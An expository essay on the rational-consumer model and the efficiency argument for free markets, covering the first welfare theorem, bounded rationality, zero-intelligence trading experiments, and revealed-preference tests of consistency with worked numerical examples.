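# The Rational Consumer in Economics: Efficiency Arguments for Free Markets and the Evidence of Systematic Choice Errors

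## The rational consumer and the efficiency argument for free markets

In economics, a rational consumer can rank all the available options, ranks them consistently, and always picks the highest-ranked one they can afford. Economists use this simplified model to predict how much people will buy when prices or incomes change. They also use it to judge whether people are better or worse off, because if people always pick the best option they can afford, others can infer from their purchases what is good for them. The classic argument that free markets are efficient depends on this inference. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have collected considerable evidence that real consumers systematically depart from the model, and economists disagree about how much of the efficiency argument still holds.

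The argument appears in Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776), where a merchant who looks only for the most valuable use of his own capital promotes the interests of society, as if "led by an invisible hand". In *Disengaging liberalism from rationality*, Sugden traces how economists in the first half of the twentieth century turned this idea into theorems about model economies. Early models assumed that people maximize utility, meaning pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto doubted that anyone could measure pleasure or compare it between people, and after him economists settled on a weaker assumption, that each person has a stable and consistent ranking of outcomes. "Utility" became a number that represents an outcome's place in that ranking.

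### Preferences, utility and choice

The ranking starts from a preference relation, which compares options two at a time. For options A and B (two baskets of groceries, for example) it records whether the person considers A at least as good as B. If each is at least as good as the other, the person is indifferent. If A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, the person strictly prefers A. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2018), in *Rationality in Economics*, give the standard definition of a rational preference relation, which has two requirements:

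- **Completeness:** for any A and B, the person considers A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Completeness rules out being unable to compare two options, which is different from being indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as strictly preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Someone with these preferences has no most preferred drink among the three.

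A utility function assigns a number to every option so that A's number is at least as high as B's exactly when A is at least as good as B. A continuous utility function exists whenever preferences are complete, transitive and continuous (roughly, tiny changes to a basket never make the ranking jump). Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 10 and 5 describe the same preference as scores of 1,000 and 1. "Maximizing utility" just means choosing the top-ranked affordable option.

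This is a narrower idea than rationality in ordinary speech. It does not imply selfishness, since the options may include what other people consume as well as what the chooser consumes. Dhami and al-Nowaihi point out that violating the two requirements does not break any law of logic or make a person irrational in the legal or psychological sense. Preferences can also meet the definition without being wise.

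Nobody can observe a person's preferences directly, so economists infer them from the person's choices. This method, called revealed preference, goes back to work by Paul Samuelson in 1938. If a shopper with 20 dollars buys basket A when she could also have afforded basket B, the economist concludes that she considers A at least as good as B. With enough purchases at enough different prices, an economist can construct a utility function that fits them, as long as the purchases pass a formal test of consistency. Consistent choices can still be mistaken, since a shopper who misreads the same label in the same way every week can pass the test.

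### The first welfare theorem

An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys the best bundle of goods they can afford at market prices, and the amount of each good that people want to buy equals the amount available. The first welfare theorem is that, under certain conditions, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

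*Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs* (Quint 2014) proves the first welfare theorem for an economy with firms. The proof is shorter without firms. In that case, each person *i* arrives with some goods, sells them at market prices *p*, and spends the proceeds on a bundle xᵢ, which costs p·xᵢ. The proof assumes that people choose rationally and that their tastes satisfy one mild condition, local non-satiation. This means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the person likes better, so nobody is ever completely satisfied.

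Suppose the theorem is false. Then we could hand out the same goods so that each person *i* gets bundle yᵢ, nobody is worse off, and at least one person, Bob, is better off.

1. Bob's new bundle costs more than his old one at market prices. He chose the old one as the best he could afford, so anything he likes better must have been out of his reach.
2. Everyone else's new bundle costs at least as much as the old one. Suppose Carol's cost less. She could then have bought it and had money to spare, and by local non-satiation some nearby bundle, still within her budget, would have pleased her even more. She would have bought that instead.
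3. Adding everyone up, the new bundles together cost more than the old ones: Σp·yᵢ > Σp·xᵢ.
4. But the new bundles cannot contain more goods in total than the old ones did, because there are no other goods. At the same prices they cannot cost more. This contradicts the previous line, so no such reallocation exists.

When the model includes firms, the proof takes one more step to reach the contradiction. If a more valuable total output were possible, at least one firm would have passed up a profit it could have made.

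The set-up assumes several conditions. Buyers and sellers are price takers, meaning that they treat prices as beyond their influence, which is reasonable when everyone is small relative to the market. Markets are complete, so everything people care about has a price. The lecture slides *GE Analysis* (2025) put this condition at the start of the theorem. There are also no externalities, which are costs or benefits of a choice that fall on other people. This last condition is implicit in the notation, because each person's utility depends only on that person's own bundle. If the fumes from Bob's car reach Carol, her well-being also depends on what Bob buys, and the cost of her own bundle is no longer enough to determine whether she is better off.

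Kenneth Arrow, co-author of a well-known proof, treated the conditions as a guide to policy in his 1972 Nobel lecture. According to Sugden, Arrow's sources of market failure were public goods (such as street lighting, which serves everyone whether or not they pay), externalities, market power, and trades in which one side knows more than the other. Each gives a government a reason to intervene.

The theorem does not rule out extreme inequality, because an allocation in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient. The second welfare theorem partly addresses this. Under further assumptions, any Pareto efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium for some initial distribution of property, so a society could in principle redistribute property first and then let people trade. Quint adds that the proof of the first theorem does not show that an equilibrium exists, which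 requires extra assumptions about tastes and endowments, or explain why trading should lead to one.

### Where rationality enters

Consumer mistakes are missing from Arrow's list because the model assumes them away. In the proof, Bob's preferences determine what he buys, which is why a bundle he likes better must cost more. They also determine what counts as making him better off. Sugden calls this the "dual role" of preferences, and the theorem is about human welfare only if the same ranking fills both roles.

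Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, break the assumption into three premises: each person is the best judge of their own well-being, one coherent and stable set of preferences governs that person's judgments, and people seek the greatest benefit according to those judgments when they choose. Any of the three can fail without the others. For example, a gambler may act on stable preferences and still be a poor judge of what is good for him, while a dieter may judge correctly what is good for her but not act on it.

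False beliefs are a problem for the efficiency argument even when preferences are coherent. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine Norman, who prefers sweet apples to pears and pears to sour apples. He picks a sour apple over a pear because he wrongly believes the apple is sweet. Taken at face value, his purchase suggests that he prefers sour apples to pears. Suppose another shopper loves sour apples but made the opposite mistake and bought a pear. Both would gain from a swap, but neither wants to trade, given the rankings that guided their purchases. The efficiency proof still holds for those rankings, but it establishes nothing about the rankings that describe what is good for them.

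A deeper difficulty arises if people have no single ranking at all. Many experiments find that choices between the same options change with details of presentation that seem irrelevant to anyone's interests. If no consistent preferences lie behind such choices, Sugden argues, the concept of Pareto efficiency is "fatally flawed", because there is no longer a fact about which allocation a person prefers. (He goes on to defend markets by the opportunities they provide, whether or not preferences are consistent.)

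Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that people's choices reveal from "normative preferences", which represent their true interests. They write that economists nearly always assume the two coincide. They expect a gap to be more likely when people end up with an option by doing nothing, the options are complex, the chooser has little personal experience, third parties are marketing the product, or costs and benefits arrive at different times. Laibson (2010), who co-wrote that paper, describes equating what people do with what they should do as a philosophical position. That seems right about the general principle, but whether Norman's apple is sweet is a question of fact, and in cases like his evidence can settle whether the choice served the chooser.

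### Simon's objection and Friedman's defence

Long before those experiments, Herbert Simon doubted that people could choose as the rational consumer does. His 1955 article, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, begins by describing "economic man", who has impressively full knowledge of his circumstances, stable preferences, and the skill to compute which course of action ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people make such computations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed replacing economic man with a chooser of limited knowledge and ability, an idea he later named bounded rationality.

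Finding the best plan can take an enormous amount of computation. Dhami and al-Nowaihi consider someone who plans spending and saving over 40 years. Even if income and spending can each be only high or low in any year, finding the best plan by working backwards from the last year may take 2⁴⁰ calculations, more than a trillion. They report that experimental subjects do not work backwards even in a three-year problem, which takes only eight calculations.

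Simon's alternative is satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then taking it. His example is a man selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. He must accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next, and he takes the first that meets his standard, which Simon called an aspiration level. He would need to know the probability of every offer on every future day to find the best possible cut-off. A satisficing seller instead starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers he receives. Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

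This may be sensible given what the seller knows, but it makes his choice weaker evidence of what he prefers. If he accepts 16,000 dollars on Monday and a buyer would have offered 25,000 on Tuesday, the sale does not show that he prefers the smaller sum. He may also sell at a different price if the same offers arrive in a different order. Simon's article gives a reason to expect satisficers to fall short of the best available option, but it does not measure how far, and Simon acknowledged that his evidence was casual observation.

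Two years earlier, Friedman (1953) had published the best-known defence of the standard model, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that a theory should not be tested by whether its assumptions are realistic, because they never are. They need only be "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", and the only way to find out whether they are is to compare the theory's predictions with experience. For example, one can predict where leaves grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, although leaves do not actually seek anything. One can also predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he knows the relevant mathematics and calculates very quickly. He does neither, but he would not be an expert unless his shots came out much as if he did.

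Friedman applied this reasoning to businesses, arguing that they behave "as if" they were maximizing their returns because firms that stray too far from the best policy lose money and eventually close. This explanation applies less easily to consumers. A household that pays too much for its telephone contract becomes a little poorer, but it stays in the market and can renew the contract next year.

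The argument is still a good defence of using the model to predict demand. A theory can forecast what happens to coffee sales when the price goes up without describing what goes on in shoppers' heads. The welfare theorem, however, uses the theory for a different purpose, and Friedman himself warned about carrying a hypothesis from one use to another. In his example, a hypothesis about a certain system of pricing may correctly predict how firms behave in the market, but it may not tell prosecutors whether there is enough evidence of a conspiracy to go to court. He thought success in one use gives some confidence about another, depending on how closely related the two are. A little arithmetic is enough to show that predicting purchases and measuring welfare are less closely related than they look.

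### What a mistaken valuation costs

Suppose firms can produce a good for 6 dollars a unit and competition keeps the price at 6. When buyers already have *q* units between them, the true marginal value of the good, or the benefit they get from one more unit, is 10 − 0.1*q* dollars. The first unit is worth nearly 10 dollars, the 40th is worth 6 and the 60th is worth 4. Rational buyers stop at 40 units, where marginal value equals price. Their consumer surplus, the value they get minus what they pay, is the area of a triangle 40 units wide and 4 dollars high, which is 80 dollars.

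Now suppose every buyer overvalues each unit by 2 dollars when choosing. Economists who study such errors call this gap between apparent and actual value, measured in money, a bias. Buyers act as if marginal value were 12 − 0.1q, so they buy 60 units. The last 20 units are worth less than they cost. The shortfall rises from almost nothing on the 41st unit to 2 dollars on the 60th, so the total loss is ½ × 20 × 2 = 20 dollars. With a bias of 4 dollars, they buy 80 units and lose ½ × 40 × 4 = 80 dollars, which equals the entire benefit of the market.

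| Overvaluation per unit | Units bought | Surplus lost | True surplus | Surplus inferred from demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40 | $0 | $80 | $80 |
| $1 | 50 | $5 | $75 | $125 |
| $2 | 60 | $20 | $60 | $180 |
| $4 | 80 | $80 | $0 | $320 |

The loss is 5b² dollars for a bias of *b* dollars. It grows with the square because a larger bias adds more unwanted units and also increases the loss on the worst of them. An error of 10 cents a unit costs these buyers 5 cents in total, so a defender of the standard model could reasonably ignore it. The same formula applies to undervaluation. Buyers who think each unit is worth 2 dollars less than it is will buy only 20 units and forgo 20 dollars of surplus.

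The last column of the table bears on Friedman's defence. An economist who observes the buyers with the 2-dollar bias will find that the demand curve 12 − 0.1q predicts their purchases exactly at every price, so the theory that they are maximizing fully passes Friedman's test. But if the economist then reads the curve as a record of value, the estimated surplus is 180 dollars, three times the true figure. This mistake can also reverse policy advice, since a tax of 2 dollars a unit would appear to destroy 20 dollars of surplus when, measured by true value, it would create 20 dollars.

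The tax offsets the bias because buyers who face a price of 8 dollars and believe that marginal value is 12 − 0.1q buy 40 units, the quantity they would have chosen without the bias. Allcott, in *Sin Taxes*, describes internalities as harms that people may impose on themselves through limited attention, misunderstanding, overconfidence or lapses of self-control. Externalities, by contrast, fall on someone else. In Bernheim and Taubinsky's model, the best tax equals the bias, much as the best pollution tax equals the damage that one more unit of pollution does to others.

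Who receives the gain depends on how the government uses the revenue. At 8 dollars a unit, the buyers spend 320 dollars on goods worth 320 dollars to them, so their surplus before any refund is zero, and the tax raises 80 dollars. If the government returns that money, the buyers have a surplus of 80 dollars, compared with 60 before the tax. If it spends the money on something they do not value, the tax makes them worse off. Bernheim and Taubinsky assume that the government refunds all the revenue, in payments that do not depend on how much anyone buys.

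The calculation also assumed that everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose instead that half the buyers are rational and the other half overvalue the good by 2 dollars, with the true value of the good spread evenly across the two groups. Without a tax, the biased half loses 10 dollars. A 2-dollar tax would stop their overbuying but make the rational half buy too little, which would also cause a 10-dollar loss. The best uniform tax is 1 dollar, the average bias, and it still leaves a loss of 5 dollars.

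To set the tax, a government needs to know the size of the bias, which it cannot work out from the biased buyers' demand curve alone because that curve reflects only the value on which they act. Bernheim and Taubinsky define the bias as the amount by which the price would have to fall before unbiased buyers bought as much as biased ones do. In the example, the price would have to fall by 2 dollars, to 4 dollars, before unbiased buyers bought 60 units. To estimate the bias in a real market, an economist needs evidence of what the same people would buy if they understood the product and acted on their own judgment.

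## Markets in which buyers and sellers bid at random

Defenders of the standard model can admit that individual shoppers make mistakes and still argue that the mistakes cancel out across a large market. Economists have examined this idea in the most extreme way, by removing rationality altogether to see how much of the market's order remains. They have studied consumers who pick baskets of goods at random and traders who bid at random in an auction.

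### Consumers who choose at random

Gary Becker described consumers who choose at random in a 1962 article, translated into Spanish as *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*. His "impulsive" household chooses as if by rolling a many-sided die, so every basket that uses up its budget is equally likely.

Suppose a household has 100 dollars to spend on bread at 2 dollars a loaf and milk at 1 dollar a litre. On a diagram with bread on the horizontal axis and milk on the vertical, the baskets that cost exactly 100 dollars form a straight line from 100 litres of milk and no bread to 50 loaves and no milk. A household choosing at random may choose any basket on this line, but the average for many such households will be close to the midpoint, 25 loaves and 50 litres.

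If the price of bread doubles to 4 dollars, the budget line ends at 25 loaves and average purchases fall to 12.5. Part of this drop occurs because the households are poorer. Economists remove that part by raising incomes until households can just afford the old average basket, which requires an income of 150 dollars. The new line runs from 150 litres to 37.5 loaves, and its midpoint is 18.75 loaves and 75 litres. Average bread purchases have still fallen by a quarter, although nobody compared prices, because only a third of the new line lies beyond 25 loaves, compared with half of the old one.

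Becker also considered "inert" households, which keep buying the same basket whenever they can. After the price rise and the income adjustment, households that used to buy fewer than 25 loaves can still afford their old baskets, but the rest cannot. If the rest were spread evenly along the old budget line, they averaged 37.5 loaves, which is now the most that anyone can buy, so their average must fall unless they all give up milk entirely. With a smaller price rise, a fall is likely but not certain.

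Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, simulated random shoppers on a spreadsheet, without adjusting their incomes. With 43 shoppers, average purchases were 42.6 units at a price of 1 dollar, 22.7 at 2 dollars and 14.5 at 4 dollars. Individuals were much more erratic, and eight of the 14 shoppers whose purchases Peck lists bought more at a higher price at least once.

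In *Choice at Finite Capacity*, Bhandari (2026) reaches a similar result for consumers who choose neither at random nor with perfect rationality. They can process only a limited amount of information, so they pick better baskets more often than worse ones but don't always pick the best. Their average demand also slopes downward once incomes are adjusted.

Becker's argument supports Friedman's "as if" defence for predicting demand, but it makes successful predictions poor evidence that people choose well. Murray (2024), in *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*, quotes Becker's remark that households can equally be said to behave "'as if' they were irrational", since downward-sloping demand fits both descriptions. Economists have to look at individual choices to tell the two apart. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments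 that use the random consumer as the rival hypothesis, and judges the "as if" defence weak.

### Do errors cancel out?

Errors that cancel in the total can still harm the people who make them. In the earlier market, the price is 6 dollars and rational buyers would buy 40 units. Suppose half the buyers overvalue each unit by 2 dollars and the other half undervalue it by 2 dollars. The first group buys 30 units and the second buys 10, so total sales are still 40 and don't reveal the errors. But each group loses 10 dollars of surplus, one by buying too much and the other by buying too little. Together they lose a quarter of the 80 dollars of surplus they would have gained by buying rationally.

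A demand curve can slope downward even when consumers' errors do not cancel. Peck points out that the random choices need not be evenly spread. If all the households lean towards bread by mistake and spend an average of 80 percent of their money on it, they will buy an average of 40 loaves when a loaf costs 2 dollars and 20 when it costs 4 dollars.

Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014), in *Gary Becker, RIP*, accepts this for the slope of demand but argues that efficiency still requires rational choices. His objection seems right for shoppers who pick baskets at random, but later experiments suggest that traders may need much less than full rationality to reach an efficient outcome, provided they know what the goods are worth to them.

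### The double auction

Becker took prices as given. Sunder (2023) notes in *The importance of structural rationality* that Becker relied on a textbook story in which an imaginary auctioneer adjusts prices until supply equals demand. Real markets rarely have such an auctioneer, so economists began to test in the laboratory whether traders could find the equilibrium price themselves.

In these experiments the good is fictitious. The experimenter assigns each buyer a value, the amount the buyer receives for obtaining a unit, and each seller a cost, the amount the seller must pay to supply one. A buyer with a value of 100 dollars who pays 85 keeps 15. Traders know only their own values or costs, but the experimenter knows them all and can calculate the equilibrium.

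Edward Chamberlin ran an early market experiment in 1948, in which buyers and sellers met at random and haggled. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, by Gjerstad and Shachat, reports that prices were volatile and the traders achieved only a fraction of the possible gains. Vernon Smith changed the rules in experiments published in 1962. In his "continuous double auction", buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time, and everyone sees them. A trade takes place when a bid and an ask meet. Prices quickly approached the equilibrium, and the traders achieved nearly all the possible gains.

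Researchers have since repeated this result many times. In a 1989 market that Sunder ran, mostly with business students, theory predicted a price between 82 and 86 dollars, and trades soon settled in the low eighties. However, *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that prices consistently move away from equilibrium when traders have market power, one of the conditions that the first welfare theorem rules out.

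### Gode and Sunder's random traders

Sunder taught a course on computerized trading at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on such trading. His students wrote programs to trade in a double auction and asked him to enter one too. He and Dan Gode wrote a strategy that took a single line of code. For a seller, it sets a random price between the seller's cost and 200 dollars. For a buyer, it bids a random amount up to the buyer's value. It has no memory and does not learn or maximize anything.

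Gode and Sunder published their comparison of these "zero-intelligence" traders with human ones in 1993. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design. Each market had 12 traders, and the experimenters used five sets of values and costs. Markets with human traders lasted four minutes, and computerized ones lasted 30 seconds. In the computerized markets, the software repeatedly picked a trader at random to name a price. When a bid and an ask crossed, the trade took place at the earlier price, and all other offers lapsed. Gode and Sunder also tested programs without the no-loss constraint, which could bid more than a good was worth to them or sell it for less than it cost.

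| Traders | How they chose prices | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Their own judgement | About 99% |
| Constrained programs | At random, but never at a loss | About 99% |
| Unconstrained programs | At random between 1 and 200 | About 90% |

Efficiency here means the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total gain possible. Suppose Ann values a unit at 10 dollars, Ben at 8 and Leo at 5, while three sellers can each supply one unit at costs of 2, 4 and 9 dollars. The total gain is largest when Ann and Ben buy from the two sellers with the lowest costs, which yields (10 + 8) − (2 + 4) = 12 dollars. Prices don't affect the total because whatever a buyer pays, a seller receives. If Leo buys a unit instead of Ben, the gain is 9 dollars and efficiency is 75 percent. If all three buyers trade with all three sellers, the gain is 23 − 15 = 8 dollars and efficiency is 67 percent.

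The high figure of 90 percent for unconstrained programs depends on the values and costs that the experimenters chose. If the third seller's cost were 21 dollars instead of 9, the same three trades would produce a total loss of 4 dollars.

Sunder and Gode were so surprised by the 99 percent figure that they spent months looking for errors in their software. They found bugs, but none that changed the result, which simple mathematical models then helped to explain. Suppose Ann values a single unit at 10 dollars and Leo values it at 5. Each makes one random bid between 0 and their own value, and the higher bid wins. Leo wins only a quarter of the time, and when he does, 5 dollars of value is lost. If he valued the unit at 9 dollars, he would win 45 percent of the time, but the loss would be only 1 dollar. Larger losses therefore happen less often, although neither bidder is trying to avoid them.

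Repeated rounds of bidding also raise efficiency, because they give traders more chances to agree. If one buyer values a unit at 1 dollar and one seller can supply it at no cost, a single random bid will be at least as high as a single random ask only half the time. Sunder reports that in the models, which collect all the bids and asks before matching the best ones, repeated rounds raise the lowest possible expected efficiency from 50 to 81 percent. *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, by Gode, Spear and Sunder, extends the work to an economy in which traders exchange two goods, and finds that random traders still reach Pareto efficient allocations.

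### Objections to the result

Gode and Sunder also wrote that prices in their constrained markets converged close to equilibrium. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this. In their simulations of 150 trading periods, the standard deviation of prices within a typical period was 8.53 with programs bidding at random, against 1.70 in experiments with people. Prices tend to settle towards the end of each period, as the buyers with high values and the sellers with low costs finish trading, but they swing again when the next period begins.

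Prices are much more stable when the trading programs learn. In Gjerstad's model, traders use past offers to estimate the chance that others will accept a given price, then choose the price with the highest expected profit. The typical standard deviation of prices was 1.74, almost the same as for people. Traders may therefore need to learn for prices to be stable, even if they can allocate goods well without learning.

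Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that even the average price comes close to equilibrium only for some shapes of supply and demand. If every seller has a cost of 50 dollars per unit and the sellers have more units than buyers want, competition should push the price down to 50. But the constrained programs never offer to sell below 50 and usually offer at much higher prices, so the average price stays above equilibrium however long they trade.

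Gjerstad and Shachat also object to Gode and Sunder's treatment of the no-loss constraint as a budget constraint that the market imposes. An auction house can refuse a bid of 150 dollars from someone who has only 100, but it cannot stop a person with 200 dollars from bidding 150 for something worth 100 to her, because it does not know its value to her. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the constraint describes the traders' own rationality, since each trader recognizes a bad deal and refuses it. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation* likewise argues that the programs are more rational than people had believed. Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter had already proved in 1975 that, without externalities, random proposals of this kind eventually lead to a Pareto efficient allocation under a simple trading procedure.

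*Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that if programs cannot keep drawing new random prices, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient, and the double auction does better than other sequential ways of trading. So the 99 percent efficiency appears to depend on both the auction's rules and the traders' ability to refuse bad deals.

### Where the values come from

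Assuming that buyers know what a good is worth to them is a larger assumption outside the laboratory. A buyer in Smith's experiments reads the value of a unit from a sheet or a screen, and the programs that bid at random are given it as an input. Neither has to work out whether an apple is sweet or how often they will use a gym. Sunder accepts that the freedom to refuse offers does not help buyers who "do not know that they should not pay more" than a good is worth to them.

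Suppose Leo believes a unit is worth 9 dollars to him when it is really worth 5. The auction works correctly but relies on Leo's mistaken value, so it now allocates the two cheapest units to Ann and Leo, at a price between 8 and 9 dollars. The gain is 13 dollars, or 100 percent efficiency, by the values the buyers acted on, but only 9 dollars out of a possible 12, or 75 percent, by their true values. Leo loses at least 3 dollars, Ben goes without, and Ann may pay more than she would have if Leo had known his true value.

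Some experiments do allow for errors of judgement. Sunder reports that markets for an asset of uncertain value reached the predicted equilibrium even when the programs used rules of thumb that psychologists know to be biased. This is evidence that a market can sometimes correct its participants' beliefs. But Ladley describes experiments in which people trade an asset that pays dividends for a fixed number of periods. Its fundamental value falls steadily as the payments run out, yet people often bid the price well above that value before the price crashes. In both cases the experimenter sets the asset's payoff in money, but the value of a gym membership depends on how often the buyer will go, and other people's bids reveal little about that.

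This work gives policymakers a reason to examine how a market operates, including whether traders can see each other's offers and have time to revise their own. But better auction rules will not help Leo, because he needs accurate information about what he is buying, and in an ordinary shop the seller may profit from his mistake.

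## Testing whether people choose consistently from a budget

Market demand can slope downward even when every household picks its basket at random, so to test whether consumers are rational, economists have to follow individuals through many purchases. They check whether what each person bought is consistent with any stable ranking of baskets.

### A contradiction in two purchases

Suppose Dora spends 10 dollars on fruit in each of two weeks. She buys more pears when pears are expensive and more apples when apples are expensive.

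| | Price of apples | Price of pears | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | $1 | $2 | $10 (bought) | $8 |
| Second week | $2 | $1 | $8 | $10 (bought) |

In the first week Dora could have bought the basket with more apples and kept 2 dollars, so she apparently prefers the one with more pears. Her second purchase implies the reverse by the same reasoning. No single ranking fits both choices, as long as for any basket there is a slightly different one she would like better (the condition of local non-satiation in the welfare theorem).

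The generalised axiom of revealed preference extends this check to any number of purchases. On occasion *i*, the shopper bought bundle xᵢ at prices pᵢ. Bundle xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ if pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ, meaning that she could have afforded xⱼ when she bought xᵢ. The preference is strict if xⱼ would have cost less. These comparisons can form chains. If x₁ is directly revealed preferred to x₂, and x₂ to x₃, then x₁ is revealed preferred to x₃ even if she never had to choose between them. The axiom requires that whenever xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, directly or through a chain, xⱼ is not strictly and directly revealed preferred to xᵢ.

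Anyone who maximizes a non-satiated utility function will satisfy the axiom. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967: if a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom, some utility function exists that would have produced all of them. To build it, one looks for a utility number Uᵢ for each bundle and a positive number λᵢ, the value of an extra dollar on that occasion, such that for every pair of purchases

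Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ).

Dora's choice in the first week requires U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁, because the basket she passed over would have cost 2 dollars less. Her choice in the second week requires U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

A shopper whose choices are inconsistent by only a few cents fails the axiom just as Dora does, so economists also measure the size of the violation. Afriat's efficiency index measures it by hypothetically shrinking the shopper's budgets. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence that she preferred it to another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than *e* times what she spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the violations disappear.

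With *e* at 0.9, Dora's reduced budget is 9 dollars, more than the 8-dollar cost of the basket she rejected, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8, the reduced budget exactly equals the cost of that basket, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 0.8, and one can read the 0.2 shortfall from 1 as the share of her budget that an economist would have to let her waste for her choices to count as consistent.

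Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, propose a different measure, the amount of money that a cunning trader could extract from the shopper. The trader buys 2 apples and 4 pears for 8 dollars at the second week's prices and sells them to Dora for 10 at the first week's. He buys the other basket for 8 dollars at the first week's prices and sells it to her for 10 at the second week's. His profit is

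p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁) = 2 + 2 = 4 dollars,

or 20 percent of the 20 dollars she spends. The trader is imaginary, and Dora does not actually lose 4 dollars, so the figure measures how badly her choices clash and not how much worse off she is.

The two measures agree here because both weeks contribute equally to the contradiction. If the rejected basket had instead cost 9.90 dollars in the first week and 5 dollars in the second, Afriat's index would be 0.99, which looks almost perfect, because cutting the first week's budget by about 1 percent is enough to remove the contradiction. The money pump would be 0.10 + 5 = 5.10 dollars, more than a quarter of her spending.

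### A Dutch panel and an American supermarket

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied Afriat's index in an experiment with 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts by clicking on a budget line on a screen. The computer drew each line at random, so a point in one account could cost more or less than a point in the other. At the end, it picked one round and one of the two accounts, each equally likely, and the participant received 0.25 euros for every point in that account.

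The best division depends on a person's attitude to risk. Putting everything in the cheaper account gives the highest average payoff, while putting equal amounts in both removes the risk. A person with any attitude to risk can pass the test, provided that their 25 choices are consistent with one another.

The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove a participant's contradictions. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory experiment with 50 rounds. Within the Dutch sample, Choi and colleagues found lower scores among older participants (by 5.1 percentage points), those with low incomes (3.3), those with less education (2.6) and women (2.4).

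They then compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of whichever member handled the finances. In their main sample of 517 households, those with a score one standard deviation higher had 18 percent more wealth, after controlling for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. Other versions of the calculation gave estimates between 15 and 19 percent, and adding earlier years' income hardly changed the result. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experiment captures an ability that also affects decisions outside it. That is plausible, but consistency was not randomly assigned, and managing a large portfolio, for instance, might make people better at this kind of task.

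Echenique and colleagues tested the real purchases of 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. The data include 14 categories of food, such as bacon, butter and coffee. Of these households, 396 violated the axiom at least once. But the violations were mostly small, with a money pump of around 6 percent of food spending, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. As in the Dutch panel, older, poorer and less educated households had more severe violations.

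A defender of the standard model can reply that some of these contradictions are not mistakes. A family may want different food when guests are staying, and grouping many products into one category can create contradictions that were absent from the original purchases. Shelf prices can also differ from what customers paid. Echenique and colleagues tested whether such errors in the price records could explain violations of this size, and could not reject that the households were rational. However, they acknowledge that their test rejects rationality less often than it should. The test also assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household at every purchase.

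### Tests that random choosers can pass

Passing a consistency test means little if almost anyone would pass it. Suppose shoppers pick at random from Dora's two budget lines. A basket from the first week is affordable in the second only if it contains at most 3⅓ apples, which is true of a third of the line. Likewise, only a third of the second week's baskets were affordable in the first. Two choices contradict each other only if each basket was affordable in the other week, which happens one time in nine, so random shoppers pass the test eight times in nine.

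If Dora had 25 dollars to spend in the second week, no choice she made could fail the test. Any basket that costs 25 dollars at the second week's prices costs at least 12.50 at the first week's, so she could not have afforded it then and never rejected it. Tests on household surveys often have this problem, because spending changes a great deal from year to year while relative prices change little. Supermarket data are better because prices there change often. The Dutch experiment used 25 randomly drawn budget lines, which gave participants many more opportunities to contradict themselves.

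Economists call a test's ability to catch inconsistent choosers its power. A common way to measure it, which Bronars introduced in 1987, is to simulate people who choose at random from the same budgets and count how many fail. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) apply this method to choices from menus instead of budgets. In one of the two experiments they analyse, participants picked one item from each of the 11 possible menus of two or more items from a set of four. Only 24 of the 20,736 possible combinations of picks fit a strict ranking, so a random chooser has a 1 in 864 chance of passing. Even so, most participants' choices in both experiments were perfectly consistent.

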